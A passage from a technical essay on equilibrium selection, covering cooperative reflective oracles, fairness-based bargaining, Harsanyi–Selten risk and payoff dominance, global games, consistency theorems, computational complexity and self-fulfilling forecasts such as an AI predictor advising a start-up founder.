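The test for dependence is all-or-nothing, which causes a different kind of failure. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* supposed that the jailer could grant an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to whichever prisoner the jailer prefers. The prisoners would then depend on the jailer, and because the utilities still add up to zero, every common probability of cooperation would be optimal again. Garrabrant agreed that the prisoners should still ignore the jailer and said that the group had not found a better notion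 of dependence.

Another reader suggested measuring dependence by the most that one player's actions can change another's utility. In this example, each prisoner can change the other's payoff by 2, while the jailer can change it by only 10⁻¹⁰. This measure easily separates the two cases, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a small influence.

Dependence is defined by queries, so the jailer doesn't even need the 10⁻¹⁰. If the first prisoner's program asks the oracle about the jailer and ignores the answer, it still counts as depending on the jailer. Both prisoners then depend on the jailer, so every outcome is optimal. A pointless line of code can thus undo the selection, just as it could move the stag hunters to another equilibrium under an ordinary reflective oracle.

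Some players leave nothing to select. Let the first player match the second's probability of cooperating, while the second always cooperates slightly less than the first:

p = q and q = max(p − ε, 0).

The only solution is p = q = 0, however small ε is. If the second player is a best responder, it defects, and the matching player defects too. Against a player that always cooperates, the matching player cooperates fully and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting.

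We could make the matching player tolerate a small shortfall, but then its opponents would profit from cooperating a little less, as NicerBot's opponents do. In a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant says the project began as a search for an agent that would cooperate with itself under every reflective oracle and never be exploited, even by ε. A cooperative oracle solves a version of the problem in which we can choose the oracle.

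### Accepting less than a fair share

A player who insists on exact equality cannot reach an agreement with someone who sincerely has a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposes that the player accept a bargain that seems unfair, as long as the other side also gets less than it would from the bargain the player considers fair.

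In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and the other agent offers 9 for you and 14 for itself. Accepting would reward its greedy demand. But if the other agent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, you can safely settle for 10 for you and 11 for it. It then gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your standard, and you both still do better than 8.

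The same idea works in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide 100 dollars and the other accepts the offer or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder thinks 50 is fair and refuses an offer of x dollars, with x below 50, with probability

y(50 − x) / (100 − x),

where y is between 1 and 2. If y is 1 and the proposer offers 40, the probability of refusal is 10/60, or 1/6. The proposer expects 5/6 of 60, which is 50, and the responder expects 5/6 of 40, which is 33⅓. Both could have had 50 if the proposer had offered it, but they still do much better than if the responder had refused outright.

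In general, an offer of x gives the proposer an expected payoff of

100 − 50y + (y − 1)x.

If y is 1, the proposer's expected payoff is 50 for every offer up to 50, so the proposer neither gains nor loses by offering less than 50. If y is 1.5, the proposer expects only 45 from an offer of 40 but still expects 50 from an offer of 50, so the fair offer is strictly better. This stronger incentive reduces the responder's expected payoff from 33⅓ to 30 when the offer is 40.

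A reply to Yudkowsky suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the dispute above, this would be 50 for the proposer and 40 for the responder, which wastes less. Critics objected that each player's standard would affect only the other's payoff, so a player could punish the other, or threaten to, without lowering their own payoff. A slightly harsher penalty gives both players a reason to be reasonable.

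*Cooperative Oracles* builds these rules into the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, that would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8. It will accept less than 2.1, but for every unit it gives up, the other must get at least 0.1 less than 1.8. In terms of actions, the first player accepts any outcome with

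p ≤ (40q + 23) / 70,

and the second applies the same rule with p and q exchanged. The only Pareto-optimal outcome that both accept is p = q = 23/30. Each player gets about 1.77, less than the 2 from full cooperation but well above the 1 from mutual defection.

Neither work explains where the standards of fairness come from. Yudkowsky takes the fair outcome as given and notes that utilities cannot be split evenly because they have no common scale. Garrabrant describes the oracle as turning a problem for the group into one for each individual, who must decide what counts as fair, and how to do so remains open.

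### Building the preference into the agents

We could instead leave the oracle unchanged and design agents that make predictions of bad outcomes inconsistent. *Reflective oracles and superationality* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that asks the oracle for both players' action probabilities. If both players would gain from a small joint change in those probabilities, the agent makes its own part of the change with a small probability. Otherwise it acts as predicted. A prediction that leaves room for a small joint improvement is therefore wrong, so it cannot be a fixed point.

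In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any such fixed point is approximately Pareto optimal, whichever reflective oracle the agents use. The simplest version has to cooperate even with a player who always defects, so Armstrong adds a fallback that defects if the expected payoff is below what defecting guarantees. Some greedier versions demand a larger share, and two of those can defect on each other. Unlike the players who settled at 23/30, they accept nothing less than they demand.

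Stag Hunt defeats this design too. If both players hunt stag with probability p, each averages

3 − 3p + 4p².

This payoff falls from 3 at p = 0 to about 2.44 at p = 3/8, then rises, passing 3 at p = 3/4 and reaching 4 at p = 1. Two hare hunters therefore can't do better by making a small change. Armstrong considers an agent that raises its probability of hunting stag anyway, and two such agents could get through the dip and both hunt stag. But an agent willing to raise its probability to 3/4 would get an average payoff of only 3/4 against someone who always hunts hare. A cooperative oracle avoids the dip because it compares whole fixed points rather than small steps.

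### Finding the outcome by elimination

The existence proof for cooperative oracles gives no procedure for finding a good fixed point. *Distributed Cooperation* describes one, based on a result that had circulated among researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The procedure divides each player's range of mixed strategies into small cells, which also divides the game's outcomes into cells. Each player ranks the outcome cells by its own payoff at the midpoint, breaking ties in favour of cells that are better for the other players.

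The players then eliminate cells in rounds. A player eliminates a cell by adopting a strategy under which it never goes along with any outcome in that cell. It cannot eliminate cells freely, because it must still have an acceptable response to everything the others might do. In each round, a random draw divides the cells already eliminated among the players, and each must keep its share eliminated. A player may also eliminate new cells, starting with those it ranks lowest. The process ends when only one cell is left.

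Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with just two cells per player, where "low" means cooperating less than half the time and "high" means more. The midpoint payoffs are:

| First player's cooperation, second player's cooperation | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| High, high | 1.75, 1.75 |
| High, low | 0.75, 2.25 |
| Low, high | 2.25, 0.75 |
| Low, low | 1.25, 1.25 |

Each player first eliminates the cell in which the other exploits it. Both would then like to eliminate low-low, but neither can. The first player, for example, has already refused to go high when the second is low, so also refusing to go low would leave it with no response. A new draw can fix this by making the second player responsible for high-low and the first for low-high. The second player can then refuse to go low at all, which eliminates both high-low and low-low, and the first can refuse to go low when the second is high, which leaves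 only high-high.

As long as at least two cells remain, some draw allows another cell to be eliminated. The remaining cells differ in at least one player's strategy, so some player can eliminate its least favourite by steering its own strategy towards another remaining cell. In that draw, the earlier eliminations are divided among the players so that each can keep to its own. The final cell must be Pareto optimal among the midpoints, because every player would have ranked a better cell higher and eliminated the final one first.

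A commenter on *Distributed Cooperation* found that this guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose the midpoint of one cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3, and the midpoint of another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. Both are Pareto optimal among the midpoints, because the third player does slightly better in the first. But the second cell may contain an outcome that gives the players 100, 100 and 3. The procedure can choose the first cell and miss this large improvement for two players, and smaller cells don't reliably prevent this. The post's author proposed a weaker guarantee, that no other outcome would make every player better off by more than some small amount. The outcome that gives 2, 2 and 3 still satisfies it, because the third player has nothing to gain. The procedure also scales poorly, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of players.

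### Designing the selection and expecting it

All these results concern what a designer could arrange. The theory does not guarantee that agents will consult a cooperative oracle rather than one under which everyone hunts hare. The elimination procedure also works only if the players agree to its rules, including the rule that they break ties in each other's favour.

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) shows how a designer can get very simple agents to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. The agents play a game repeatedly, and each knows only its own actions and payoffs, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A content agent almost always repeats its previous action, and a discontent agent acts at random. After receiving a payoff u, a discontent agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is small. A content agent whose action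 or payoff changes stays content with the same probability and otherwise becomes discontent.

Dividing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma by 4 puts them in the required range, with each player getting 0.5 from mutual cooperation and 0.25 from mutual defection. If ε is 0.01, two discontent players both become content with probability 0.01 after mutual cooperation and 0.001 after mutual defection. Once both are content, they rarely try anything new. Marden and colleagues prove that as ε shrinks to zero, such agents spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires that every group of agents be affected by the rest.

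In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents therefore cooperate, but only because both follow the rule. Either could earn more in a given round by defecting while the other cooperates. The paper's main example is a wind farm, where one operator programs all the turbines and wants the greatest total power, so no turbine has a separate incentive to depart from the rule, though agents with different owners might.

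To predict that agents will reach a good outcome unaided, we would need a reason for each of them to do its part. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises an argument of this kind for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. It constructs bargaining strategies that each agent plausibly has its own incentive to adopt. If all the agents adopt them, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. The two friends would each get at least 2, but they would still have to settle whether to go to the cinema or stay at home.

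## Payoff dominance, risk dominance and symmetry

A cooperative oracle gets two hunters to hunt stag because someone chose that oracle for them. Harsanyi and Selten instead wanted a theory for players who share only their rationality and their knowledge of the game. As van Damme explains, their 1988 book is based on three requirements: the theory must recommend exactly one strategy profile in every game, the profile must be an equilibrium, and the recommendation must depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on who the players are or how they came to be playing.

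Two of their rules for comparing equilibria select different outcomes in Stag Hunt. Payoff dominance selects stag, which gives each hunter a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so risk dominance selects hare.

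The products reflect how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. A hunter should hunt stag only if they are more than 75% sure that the other will. If we draw each hunter's confidence at random between 0 and 1, both prefer stag in 1/16 of cases and both prefer hare in 9/16, again a ratio of 1 to 9.

For two-player games with two actions each and two strict equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten showed that risk dominance is the only way of comparing the equilibria that meets four conditions. The comparison must always either select one equilibrium or result in a tie. It must result in a tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to a player must never count against that equilibrium. Finally, the result must depend only on the players' best responses.

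Payoff dominance violates the last condition. Suppose a neighbour gives each hunter 2 whenever the other one hunts hare. Neither hunter can influence their own gift, so each still needs to be 75% sure of the other before hunting stag. But each hunter now gets 5 if both hunt hare and still gets 4 if both hunt stag, so payoff dominance switches from stag to hare. An agent made from a single oracle call uses only the difference between its two actions' utilities, which the gift doesn't change.

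### The tracing procedure

Outside these small games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using a tracing procedure, in which players start from rough guesses about each other and adjust their plans until the plans are consistent.

In Stag Hunt, each hunter first supposes that the other already knows which equilibrium they will play. A hunter who gives the stag equilibrium a probability above 3/4 will hunt stag. The other hunter doesn't know this probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the initial guess is that each hunts stag with probability 1/4. The procedure then raises a number t from 0 to 1. At stage t, a hunter's payoff is

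(1 − t) × (payoff against the guess) + t × (payoff against the other's current plan).

At t = 0, hunting stag is worth 4 × 1/4 = 1 and hunting hare is worth 3, so both players plan to hunt hare. As t increases, hunting stag is worth only 1 − t, so neither player changes plans and the procedure ends with both hunting hare.

Other guesses can lead to other outcomes. Suppose the first hunter expects the second to hunt stag with probability 0.9, while the second expects the first to do so with probability 0.5. The first initially plans to hunt stag and the second hare. The value of stag is 3.6(1 − t) for the first hunter, which falls to 3 at t = 1/6, and 2 + 2t for the second, which reaches 3 only at t = 1/2. The first therefore switches to hare before the second would switch to stag, and both hunt hare. If we raise the 0.5 to a value between 0.7 and 0.75, the second hunter switches first and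 both hunt stag. At exactly 0.7 both would switch at the same moment, and paths lead from there to all three equilibria. A refined version of the procedure resolves such ties, and in van Damme's Stag Hunt it selects the mixed equilibrium.

The complete theory adds small errors to every strategy, splits the game into parts where it can, removes redundant strategies and then compares the remaining equilibria, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Its answers are precise: if one of two people dividing a dollar can take 36 cents instead of reaching an agreement, that person gets 60 cents, but if the alternative is 25 cents or less, the split stays even. Some answers are hard to defend. Van Damme reports that duplicating a strategy can change the solution, and that three equilibria can risk-dominate one another in a cycle. When Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of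 a painting that might be a forgery, the predicted price jumped at certain points, and they could not plausibly explain why.

Harsanyi and Selten admitted in a postscript that their case for putting payoff dominance first was not compelling. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi dropped payoff comparisons and replaced the comparisons between pairs of equilibria with a single comparison of the risks of all the equilibria.

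### What a promise to hunt stag is worth

The postscript responded to an argument Robert Aumann published in 1990. The argument depends on hares being scarce, so that two hare hunters get only 2 each, while a lone hare hunter still gets 3. Suppose the hunters promise each other the evening before to hunt stag. A hunter who means to keep the promise wants the other to hunt stag, since the payoff is then 4 instead of 0. So does a hunter who means to go after hares, since the payoff is then 3 instead of 2. Either kind of hunter would make the same promise, so it gives no information about what the speaker will do.

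Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point. They concluded that talking would not produce payoff dominance unless the players' idea of rationality already included it.

Aumann's argument depends on the payoffs. When hares always pay 3, a hare hunter doesn't care what the other hunter does, so he has nothing to gain by lying. The argument also assumes that the speaker has already decided what to do. A hunter who has not decided, and who expects the other to believe his promise, does best to promise stag and then hunt it. Charness (1998) reports in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would lead people to the better equilibrium anyway.

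Both sides can be right, because talking creates its own equilibrium problem. Keeping such promises is a best response if hunters generally believe them, but if hunters generally ignore them, nobody has a reason to change plans after hearing one. Talking therefore helps only if the hunters already share a convention of believing promises.

### Slightly different views of the same game

Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) gives an argument for risk dominance that does not appeal to caution. In a global game, the players are unsure of the payoffs, and each privately observes them with a small error. The following example adapts one from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000).

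Let h be the value of a hare, with the payoffs for hunting stag unchanged. Each hunter sees h plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Beforehand, the hunters consider every value of h equally likely. Suppose each hunts stag after seeing a value below some cutoff k and hare after seeing a higher one. A hunter who sees k thinks the other is equally likely to have seen more or less, so hunting stag is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. The two options must be equally good at the cutoff, so k = 2. If the true value is 3, both hunters are almost certain to see values well above 2 and hunt hare.

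No other strategy survives. A hunter who sees more than 4 should hunt hare whatever the other does. If a hunter sees 3.9, there is about a 24% chance that the other has seen more than 4 and will hunt hare. Stag is therefore worth at most about 3.04, so this hunter should hunt hare as well. The same argument applies down to 3.78, which becomes the new boundary. The other hunter can reason the same way, which lowers the boundary to 3.60, and further rounds lower it to 3.44, 3.31 and so on towards 2. A similar argument, starting with hunters who see a negative value, raises the lower boundary from 0 towards 2.

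Smaller errors slow the process down but do not change where it ends. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player games with two actions each, players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise approaches zero. With no noise, both equilibria are possible again. Morris and Shin attribute the usual indeterminacy to two simplifying assumptions, that everyone knows the payoffs and knows that everyone else knows them, and that in equilibrium the players are certain what the others will do.

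### Which small uncertainty?

With more players, the tracing procedure and the global game can give different answers. Suppose that a stag pays each hunter 1 if all n of them hunt it and 0 otherwise, while a hare always pays x. The tracing procedure starts from the guess that each hunter goes after the stag with probability 1 − x, independently of the rest, so it picks stag if

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

In the global game, a hunter at the cutoff considers every possible number of other stag hunters equally likely. The probability that all the others hunt stag is therefore 1/n, so the global game selects stag if 1/n > x. It agrees with the tracing procedure for two hunters, but the two can differ for three. If x = 0.35, the tracing procedure selects stag because 0.65², about 0.42, is greater than 0.35, but the global game selects hare because 1/3 is less than 0.35.

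*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, provided that players have more reason to choose a high action when others do. But the surviving equilibrium may depend on fine details of the noise. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009) showed that, for a given game, only these details can affect the selection, so it doesn't matter, for example, which feature of the game the players are unsure about.

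Adding an option can change which equilibrium is selected, even if nobody uses that option. Basteck and colleagues describe lenders who must either withdraw their money from a borrower or extend an unsecured loan, and the global game selects withdrawal. When the lenders can also demand collateral, it selects the unsecured loan.

An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who are themselves responding to beliefs in the same way. In Stag Hunt, both actions are rationalizable. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that, if the players' beliefs may range over enough possible payoffs, an arbitrarily small change in those beliefs can make any chosen rationalizable action the only rationalizable one.

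A small change here means one that leaves a player's beliefs almost the same up to any given depth, where depth counts beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Ann is certain that hares are worth 3, certain that Bob is certain of it, and so on for a hundred levels, except that the hunter at the last level believes hares are poisonous and so hunts stag. A hunter who is certain of facing that one also hunts stag, because a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare only 3, and the same reasoning carries back through all hundred levels to Ann. If the last hunter instead believes that hares are worth 5, Ann hunts hare, even though her beliefs at the first ninety-nine levels are the same in both cases.

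Global games select hare because each player observes the true payoffs with a private error. A modeller who uses this result to predict behaviour has to argue that the actual players are uncertain in the same way.

### When the hunters share an oracle

If the hunters' programs contain the exact payoffs and both hunters consult the same reflective oracle, neither has the doubts that the global game depends on. Under an oracle that leads both to hunt stag, each is certain that the other will hunt stag, so the 75% threshold is met. Risk dominance then gives no reason to expect one oracle over another.

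Dogra (2024), in *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics*, objects that equilibrium assumptions relate people's beliefs and actions without describing any process that would make them fit together. In one of Dogra's examples, several people each try to match a number that none of them has seen, and each can see the others' average action. In one equilibrium, they all copy the average and are exactly right. The same objection can be raised against the hunters' certainty and against a shared oracle. Dogra recommends modelling how people form their beliefs rather than adding selection rules.

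The global-game argument still holds when the hunters share an oracle, if they have private information. Suppose each hunter's program receives its own slightly wrong value for a hare, rounded to one of finitely many closely spaced numbers. A hunter can use the oracle to learn how the other would respond to each value, but not which value the other has seen. If we treat each hunter at each value as a separate player, then by the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues the oracle must produce an equilibrium of the noisy game. The elimination argument applies to every such equilibrium, so under every reflective oracle, hunters who see a value near 3 hunt hares.

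Real agents have no oracle, and limited computing time could give them private errors even when they have all the facts. Suppose the value of a hare depends on a calculation too long to finish, and each hunter stops early with an estimate. If the hunters run different programs, their errors may be largely independent. The estimates then act like private observations, which favour hare. If both hunters run the same program for the same length of time, they get the same estimate. Each then knows what the other believes, and both equilibria are possible again. Risk dominance is therefore a better guide to agents that different people built separately than to copies of one agent.

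### Identical agents

Symmetry seems a more promising rule for copies. Two agents that run the same program in the same situation must choose each action with the same probability. Harsanyi and Selten reached a similar requirement by reasoning that if a recommendation may depend only on the structure of the game, a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution.

Symmetry does not select an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, because all three equilibria are symmetric. Douglas Hofstadter proposed a stronger rule in 1983, which he called superrationality. Superrational players know that they will all choose alike, so they pick whichever common action pays best. They hunt stag, and they also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which no Nash equilibrium allows. The rule relies mostly on comparing payoffs, as payoff dominance does, but it also requires players to treat their own choice as settling the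 other's. The causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues do not do this.

In other games, symmetry rules out the outcomes that the players need. In Chicken, the equilibria in which one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3 are not symmetric. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. They crash one time in four and average 1.5 each, whereas tossing a single coin to decide who swerves would give them 2 each. Superrational drivers also manage 2, by both swerving. But suppose two identical robots have two jobs to do, and succeed only if they take different ones. If each takes the first job with probability p, they succeed with probability

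2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 1/2.

Reflective oracles impose the same restriction on exact copies. If both drivers make the same query, the oracle sets only one answer probability, and in Chicken it must be 1/2. A redundant line in one driver's code lifts the restriction, so one driver can swerve while the other goes straight. Serial numbers would also distinguish the robots, but the robots would still need a convention for assigning jobs by number.

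The two friends who disagree about going to the cinema fare worse under Harsanyi and Selten's symmetry requirement. The product of the deviation losses is 3 × 2 = 6 for either activity, so neither risk-dominates the other. Because the theory has to treat the friends alike, it recommends the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5 and gets an average payoff of only 1.2. If just one friend gave in, both would get at least 2.

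Harsanyi and Selten select an equilibrium using only the game's structure, which also excludes evidence that the friends could use. Suppose the first friend, who prefers the cinema, has turned down another invitation with a guaranteed payoff of 2.5. The second could infer that the first expects to get 3, and so go to the cinema as well. Van Damme describes a game of this form and explains that Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not permit this inference. The theory predicts that the first friend will accept the invitation, because the mixed equilibrium gives a lower payoff, so the second must conclude that turning it down was a mistake.

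### Consistency brings every equilibrium back

Payoff dominance can contradict itself, as another of van Damme's examples shows. A third player can either end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play. If those two both choose A, all three players get 2. If they both choose B, they get 3 each and the third player gets nothing. If they choose differently, nobody gets anything. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium in which the third player lets them play and they choose A over the one in which the third player ends the game, because everyone gets 2 instead of 1. But once the third player has let them play, B gives both of them more than A, so payoff dominance picks B in the remaining game.

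A selection rule is consistent if this never happens. Whenever it selects a strategy profile, we can fix the strategies of some of the players, look at the smaller game that the others are left with, and find that the rule selects their part of the profile there too. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that consistency is incompatible with selection. Their theorem covers finite games with mixed strategies, and rules that assign a set of strategy profiles to each game. Suppose that a rule meets three conditions:

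- **Existence:** it selects at least one profile in every game.
- **One-player rationality:** in a game with one player, it selects only strategies that maximise that player's expected payoff.
- **Consistency:** it meets the condition just described.

The rule must then select every Nash equilibrium of every game, and nothing else.

The rule selects only Nash equilibria. If we fix the strategies of all players but one, consistency and one-player rationality require the remaining player's strategy to be a best response. The same is true for each player, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. To show that the rule selects every equilibrium, the proof builds the original game into a larger one whose only solution is the chosen equilibrium.

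For Stag Hunt, one additional player is enough. A gamekeeper can close the wood where the hares live, and anyone who hunts hare while it is closed gets −1. The gamekeeper gains 2 by closing the wood if anyone hunts hare, loses 1 by closing it if both hunt stag, and gets 0 by leaving it open. All three choose at the same time. The only equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt stag and the gamekeeper to leave the wood open. By existence, a rule that meets the three conditions must select it. If we hold the gamekeeper to leaving the wood open, the hunters are playing the ordinary Stag Hunt, so by consistency the rule must select both hunting stag in that game too.

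A different gamekeeper can frighten away the deer, so that stag hunters get nothing. This gamekeeper gains 2 by doing so if anyone hunts stag, loses 1 if both hunt hare, and gets 0 by leaving the deer alone. The only equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt hare and the gamekeeper to leave the deer alone. Fixing the gamekeeper's choice again leaves the ordinary Stag Hunt, so the rule must select both hunting hare there too.

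The following argument is an inference from Norde and colleagues' theorem about games, not a published result. Consistency is an especially natural requirement when other agents are ordinary parts of the environment, as they are for reflective oracles. One gamekeeper might weigh the options and leave the deer alone, while another runs a one-line program that always leaves them alone. Hunters who can predict both gamekeepers face the same payoffs in either case. A rule that gives the hunters different advice in the two cases must distinguish agents from their surroundings, a distinction Fallenstein and colleagues set out to remove.

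Reflective oracles in general allow every Nash equilibrium and so meet all three conditions. A cooperative oracle does not meet the consistency condition. Under it, the hunters go after hares when the gamekeeper weighs up the options, because there is no other fixed point, but after the stag when the gamekeeper is the one-line program. A defender of selection could reply that the two situations are different, since hunters with only one equilibrium have no coordination problem. That is a reasonable position for someone designing the agents, but someone trying to predict them would first have to decide which programs count as players.

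The difficulty remains when the number of players is fixed. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, place three other conditions on a selection rule. Players must give some probability to an action that is better than every alternative whatever the others do. Duplicate actions must make no difference. If the rule selects the same profile in two games, it must also select that profile when a coin toss decides between the games after the players have chosen. The only rule that meets all three conditions and selects something in every game is the one that selects every Nash equilibrium.

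Payoff dominance conflicts with the coin-toss condition. Take a Stag Hunt in which the first hunter gets 5 for hunting hare while the second hunts stag, and the second gets only 1 for hunting hare while the first hunts stag. Hare is better for the first hunter whatever the second does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare. The same is true if we exchange the hunters' roles. A fair coin toss between these two games has the same average payoffs as the ordinary Stag Hunt, where payoff dominance picks stag.

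A similar pair of games rules out risk dominance. If two hare hunters get −1 and 7 instead of 3 each, both hunting stag is the only equilibrium, whichever player gets the −1. The two games' payoffs again average to those of Stag Hunt, where risk dominance selects hare. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) derives the same full set of Nash equilibria from four axioms, without assuming that numerical utilities can represent the players' preferences.

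### The cost of computing a selection

Even if everyone accepted a selection rule, they would still need to be able to apply it. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) compares the difficulty of finding any equilibrium with that of finding the one that the tracing procedure selects.

A network has 2ⁿ points, each labelled with a string of n bits. Arrows join some of the points into separate paths and loops. Two short programs give the next and previous points for any label, and one path starts at the all-zeros label. A path can pass through a large share of the points, so following it can take a number of steps exponential in n.

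Finding any other end of any path is the defining problem of the complexity class PPAD. Finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all games, but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check.

The tracing procedure has to find the far end of the path that starts at zero. We can check that a proposed answer is the end of a path, but there is no known quick way to check that it is the end of the right one. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium selected by the tracing procedure is also PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The same holds for finding the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches, although this classic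 algorithm for two-player games was long considered simple.

Selecting an equilibrium by payoff dominance can also be computationally hard. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least some stated amount. Finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard, because knowing its payoffs would be enough to decide this. A computer can quickly find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, however, because correlated equilibria form a convex set defined by linear inequalities.

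These results concern the worst cases among large games, but Stag Hunt takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In a large game, two agents might agree to use the tracing procedure but run out of time at different points along the path, leaving each unsure which equilibrium the other was heading for.

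## Predictions that help make themselves true

Anna's forecast affected her own running. A forecaster can face a similar selection problem whenever the audience acts on the forecast. If a trusted analyst announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down.

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that effects of this kind make accurate economic forecasting impossible. He thought any authoritative public forecast would change what people did, and so change the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that at least one public forecast will come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Whether voters move toward the candidate who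 is ahead in the polls or the one behind, a continuous curve across Anna's square has to meet the diagonal at least once, and may meet it more than once.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the subject into machine learning with performative prediction, a framework in which the data depend on the predictive model in use. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. The framework has two standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data better while the first one is in use. It is performatively optimal if no replacement would have lower error once the data had changed in response to the replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point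 out that a model's error can therefore be reduced by learning, which fits the model to the world as it is, or by steering, which pushes the world towards something easier to predict.

The four researchers also proved that repeated retraining leads to a unique stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. For a single forecast with squared error, the condition is that any change in the forecast changes the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of that change. The lazy Anna, with f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x, meets this condition. If she starts at 70% and always forecasts the latest true probability, her next forecasts are 38%, 57% and 46%, and they converge to 50%.

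Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, does not assume continuity. A forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that pass a wide range of accuracy tests chosen in advance, using little more data or computing time than ordinary learning needs. The contrary Anna, for example, could announce 49% or 51% with equal probability. She runs after the first and stays in bed after the second, so she runs half the time and her average forecast is 50%. Only a test fine enough to separate 49% from 51% would show that her forecasts are inaccurate.

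Accurate forecasts can still be poor. When confidence made Anna more likely to run, a forecast of even odds was correct every day but gave no information about which days she would run. A forecast of either 0 or 1 would also have been correct, with no error. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every such test and still have the largest squared error of any available forecaster.

### Three accurate forecasts for one start-up

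Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an AI predictor how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the predictor publishes the probability p, the true probability becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

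| Published forecast | Resulting probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

If the predictor gives no answer, the probability is 0.4. The accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but 0.8 is unstable because the slope of g there is about 1.17, so a small departure from 0.8 produces a larger one. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.49 and 0.79, so small departures shrink.

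One way to choose a forecast is to start from a baseline and repeatedly work out what would happen if the predictor published the latest number. The founder starts from the baseline of 0.4. Publishing 0.4 would give 0.31, publishing 0.31 would give 0.23, and the next values are 0.17 and 0.14, approaching 0.1. Every starting point below 0.8 leads to 0.1 and every one above it leads to 0.9, so two almost identical companies with baselines of 0.79 and 0.81 would get forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9.

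### Choosing by score

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise the expected score, at least when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. The logarithmic rule, which developers also use to train language models, scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Reversing the sign gives a loss. If p is accurate, its expected loss is

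−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

measured in nats. This is 0.325 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.500 for 0.8. The score therefore rejects 0.8 and leaves a tie between a start-up that almost certainly fails and one that almost certainly succeeds.

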